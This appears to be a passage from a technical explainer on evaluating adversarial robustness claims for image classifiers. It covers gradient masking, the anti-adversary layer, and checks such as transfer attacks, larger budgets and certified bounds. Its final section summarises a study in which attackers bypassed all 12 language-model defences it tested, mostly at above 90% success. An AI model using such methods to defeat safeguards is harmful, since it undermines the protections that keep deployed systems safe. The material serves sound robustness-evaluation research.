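These failures can change the outcome of a comparison. Under ordinary PGD with a Euclidean budget of 1.0, a network 16 times as wide as another appeared about 10 points more robust. Correcting for the first two causes reduced the difference to 0.41 points. An adversarially trained network was much less affected. Its accuracy under PGD fell only from 65.58% to 64.82%.

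### When training teaches a network to mask gradients

Adversarial training lowers the loss on images that the training attack finds. A network can do this by classifying all nearby images correctly, or by making the attack miss the ones it gets wrong. Uesato and colleagues cite earlier work showing that training against a single-step attack can cause gradient masking unless the attack starts from a random point. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) found that training against first-order attacks on MNIST also caused a network to mask its gradients.

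A defence that weakens the training attack can therefore undo the benefits of adversarial training. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training appeared to have 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but BPDA reduced this to 30%. Mądry and colleagues' network, which doesn't use the encoding, has 47%. In the table above, adversarially trained ME-Net has 32% accuracy, while the same architecture achieves more than 40% with adversarial training alone.

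### The anti-adversary layer

The anti-adversary layer raises confidence in the label the static model already predicts, so it barely moves the decision boundary but makes the loss nearly flat on either side of it.

The effect can be extreme in a two-class linear classifier. If the weight vector for CIFAR-10 images has length 5, as in the earlier example, and all the weights have the same size, each sign step of 0.15 changes the log-odds by about 42, ignoring the limits on pixel values. Two steps take an image with log-odds of 0.1 to about 83, and one with log-odds of −0.1 to about −83. Before refinement, these two images can differ by only a fifth of a level in each colour value. After refinement, the classifier is almost certain about both, so the cross-entropy is practically zero on the correct side of the boundary and about 83 on the other.

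Alfarra and colleagues reported 79.2% accuracy at a budget of 8/255 for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with this layer. Croce and colleagues attributed the apparent gain to masking. They pointed out that high confidence almost everywhere causes numerical problems both for PGD and for attacks such as Square, which compare output scores.

They tested this explanation with RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label, so flat scores don't affect it. With 10,000 queries per image, RayS reduced accuracy to 66.6% both with and without the layer. Images that APGD made on the static model reduced accuracy further, to 63.7% in both cases. Alfarra and colleagues had also tried attacks that use only labels, and measured 86.0% accuracy for both models. That was close to the 88.0% accuracy on clean images, so Croce and colleagues suspected that the attacks had been misused or run for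 too few steps.

The layer therefore added no measurable robustness, and a simple transfer attack removed 15.5 points from the reported figure. Computing a Hessian would not have exposed the problem, because the layer's sign steps leave no Hessian-dependent term in the gradient, and an attack that uses curvature would face the same flat loss. Croce and colleagues found that numerical errors moved the decision boundary in rare cases, but this stopped when they reduced the layer's step size.

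### Checks for overstated robustness

**Transfer attacks** take little computation and don't require a gradient through the defence. They can prove that a defence has a weakness, but their failure is little evidence that it is robust, as the denoiser's results showed. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they typically can't disprove a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%.

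Gradient-free attacks can find adversarial examples that masked gradients hide. If they find many that a well-run gradient attack misses, the gradients are probably misleading. Uesato and colleagues used SPSA, a gradient-free attack, to check an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and found little sign of masking. The network's accuracy was 51% under SPSA and 47% under PGD, a gradient attack. PGD failed and SPSA succeeded on only 0.2% of images.

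But gradient-free attacks need many queries, and with too few, even an undefended network can look robust. SPSA reduced an undefended ImageNet network's accuracy to 29% with 256 estimates per step, and to 0% with 8,192. Uesato and colleagues tested PixelDefend on only 100 images because of the computation required. Randomness can also make these attacks fail. ME-Net withstood score-based and label-based attacks in its designers' tests, but lost much of its accuracy when Tramèr and colleagues averaged its gradients.

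**Larger budgets** should eventually reduce accuracy to zero. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A deterministic classifier must then give every image the same label, so its accuracy is at most 10% if there are ten equally common classes. The paper proposing the error-correcting codes defence reported nearly 40% at this budget, which showed that its attack was failing. Accuracy that rises with the budget, as it did once for CLIPure, is another warning sign. However, an attack that reduces accuracy to zero at a large budget may still be weak at the smaller budget that matters.

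Plotting the loss against the number of steps shows whether an attack has run for long enough. If the loss is still rising or accuracy is still falling, the evaluator should use more steps. On k-winners-take-all, the loss fluctuated throughout 400 PGD steps, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. A level curve doesn't prove that the attack has found the worst case, because the loss may be saturated, as can happen on the anti-adversary layer.

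**Certified bounds** limit how much any attack, including one that uses curvature, could still gain. Lee and Chandrakasan compared their improved PGD with such bounds on four small networks trained to be provably robust.

| Network and budget | Certified accuracy | Ordinary PGD | Improved PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.4 | 52.40% | 54.96% | 54.09% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 75.81% | 78.96% | 77.35% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 49.80% | 51.76% | 51.18% |
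| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 22.40% | 23.49% | 22.86% |

On the last network, no attack could lower accuracy by more than another 0.46 points. The first network's certified accuracy is its exact robust accuracy, so the improved attack still missed adversarial examples for 1.69% of the images. When the certified accuracy is only a lower bound, a gap between it and the accuracy under attack may mean that the attack is weak or that the bound is loose. Certificates this tight are rare for large networks.

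### Text models

Gradients are often a weaker guide for language models because text is made of separate tokens. A small gradient step usually lands between tokens, at a point that corresponds to no text, and replacing it with a nearby token can undo the improvement. A failed gradient attack is therefore weak evidence that a text model is robust. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 language model defences with gradient methods, reinforcement learning, random search and human testers. They bypassed all 12, with success rates above 90% for most, although most of the defences' designers had reported rates near zero.
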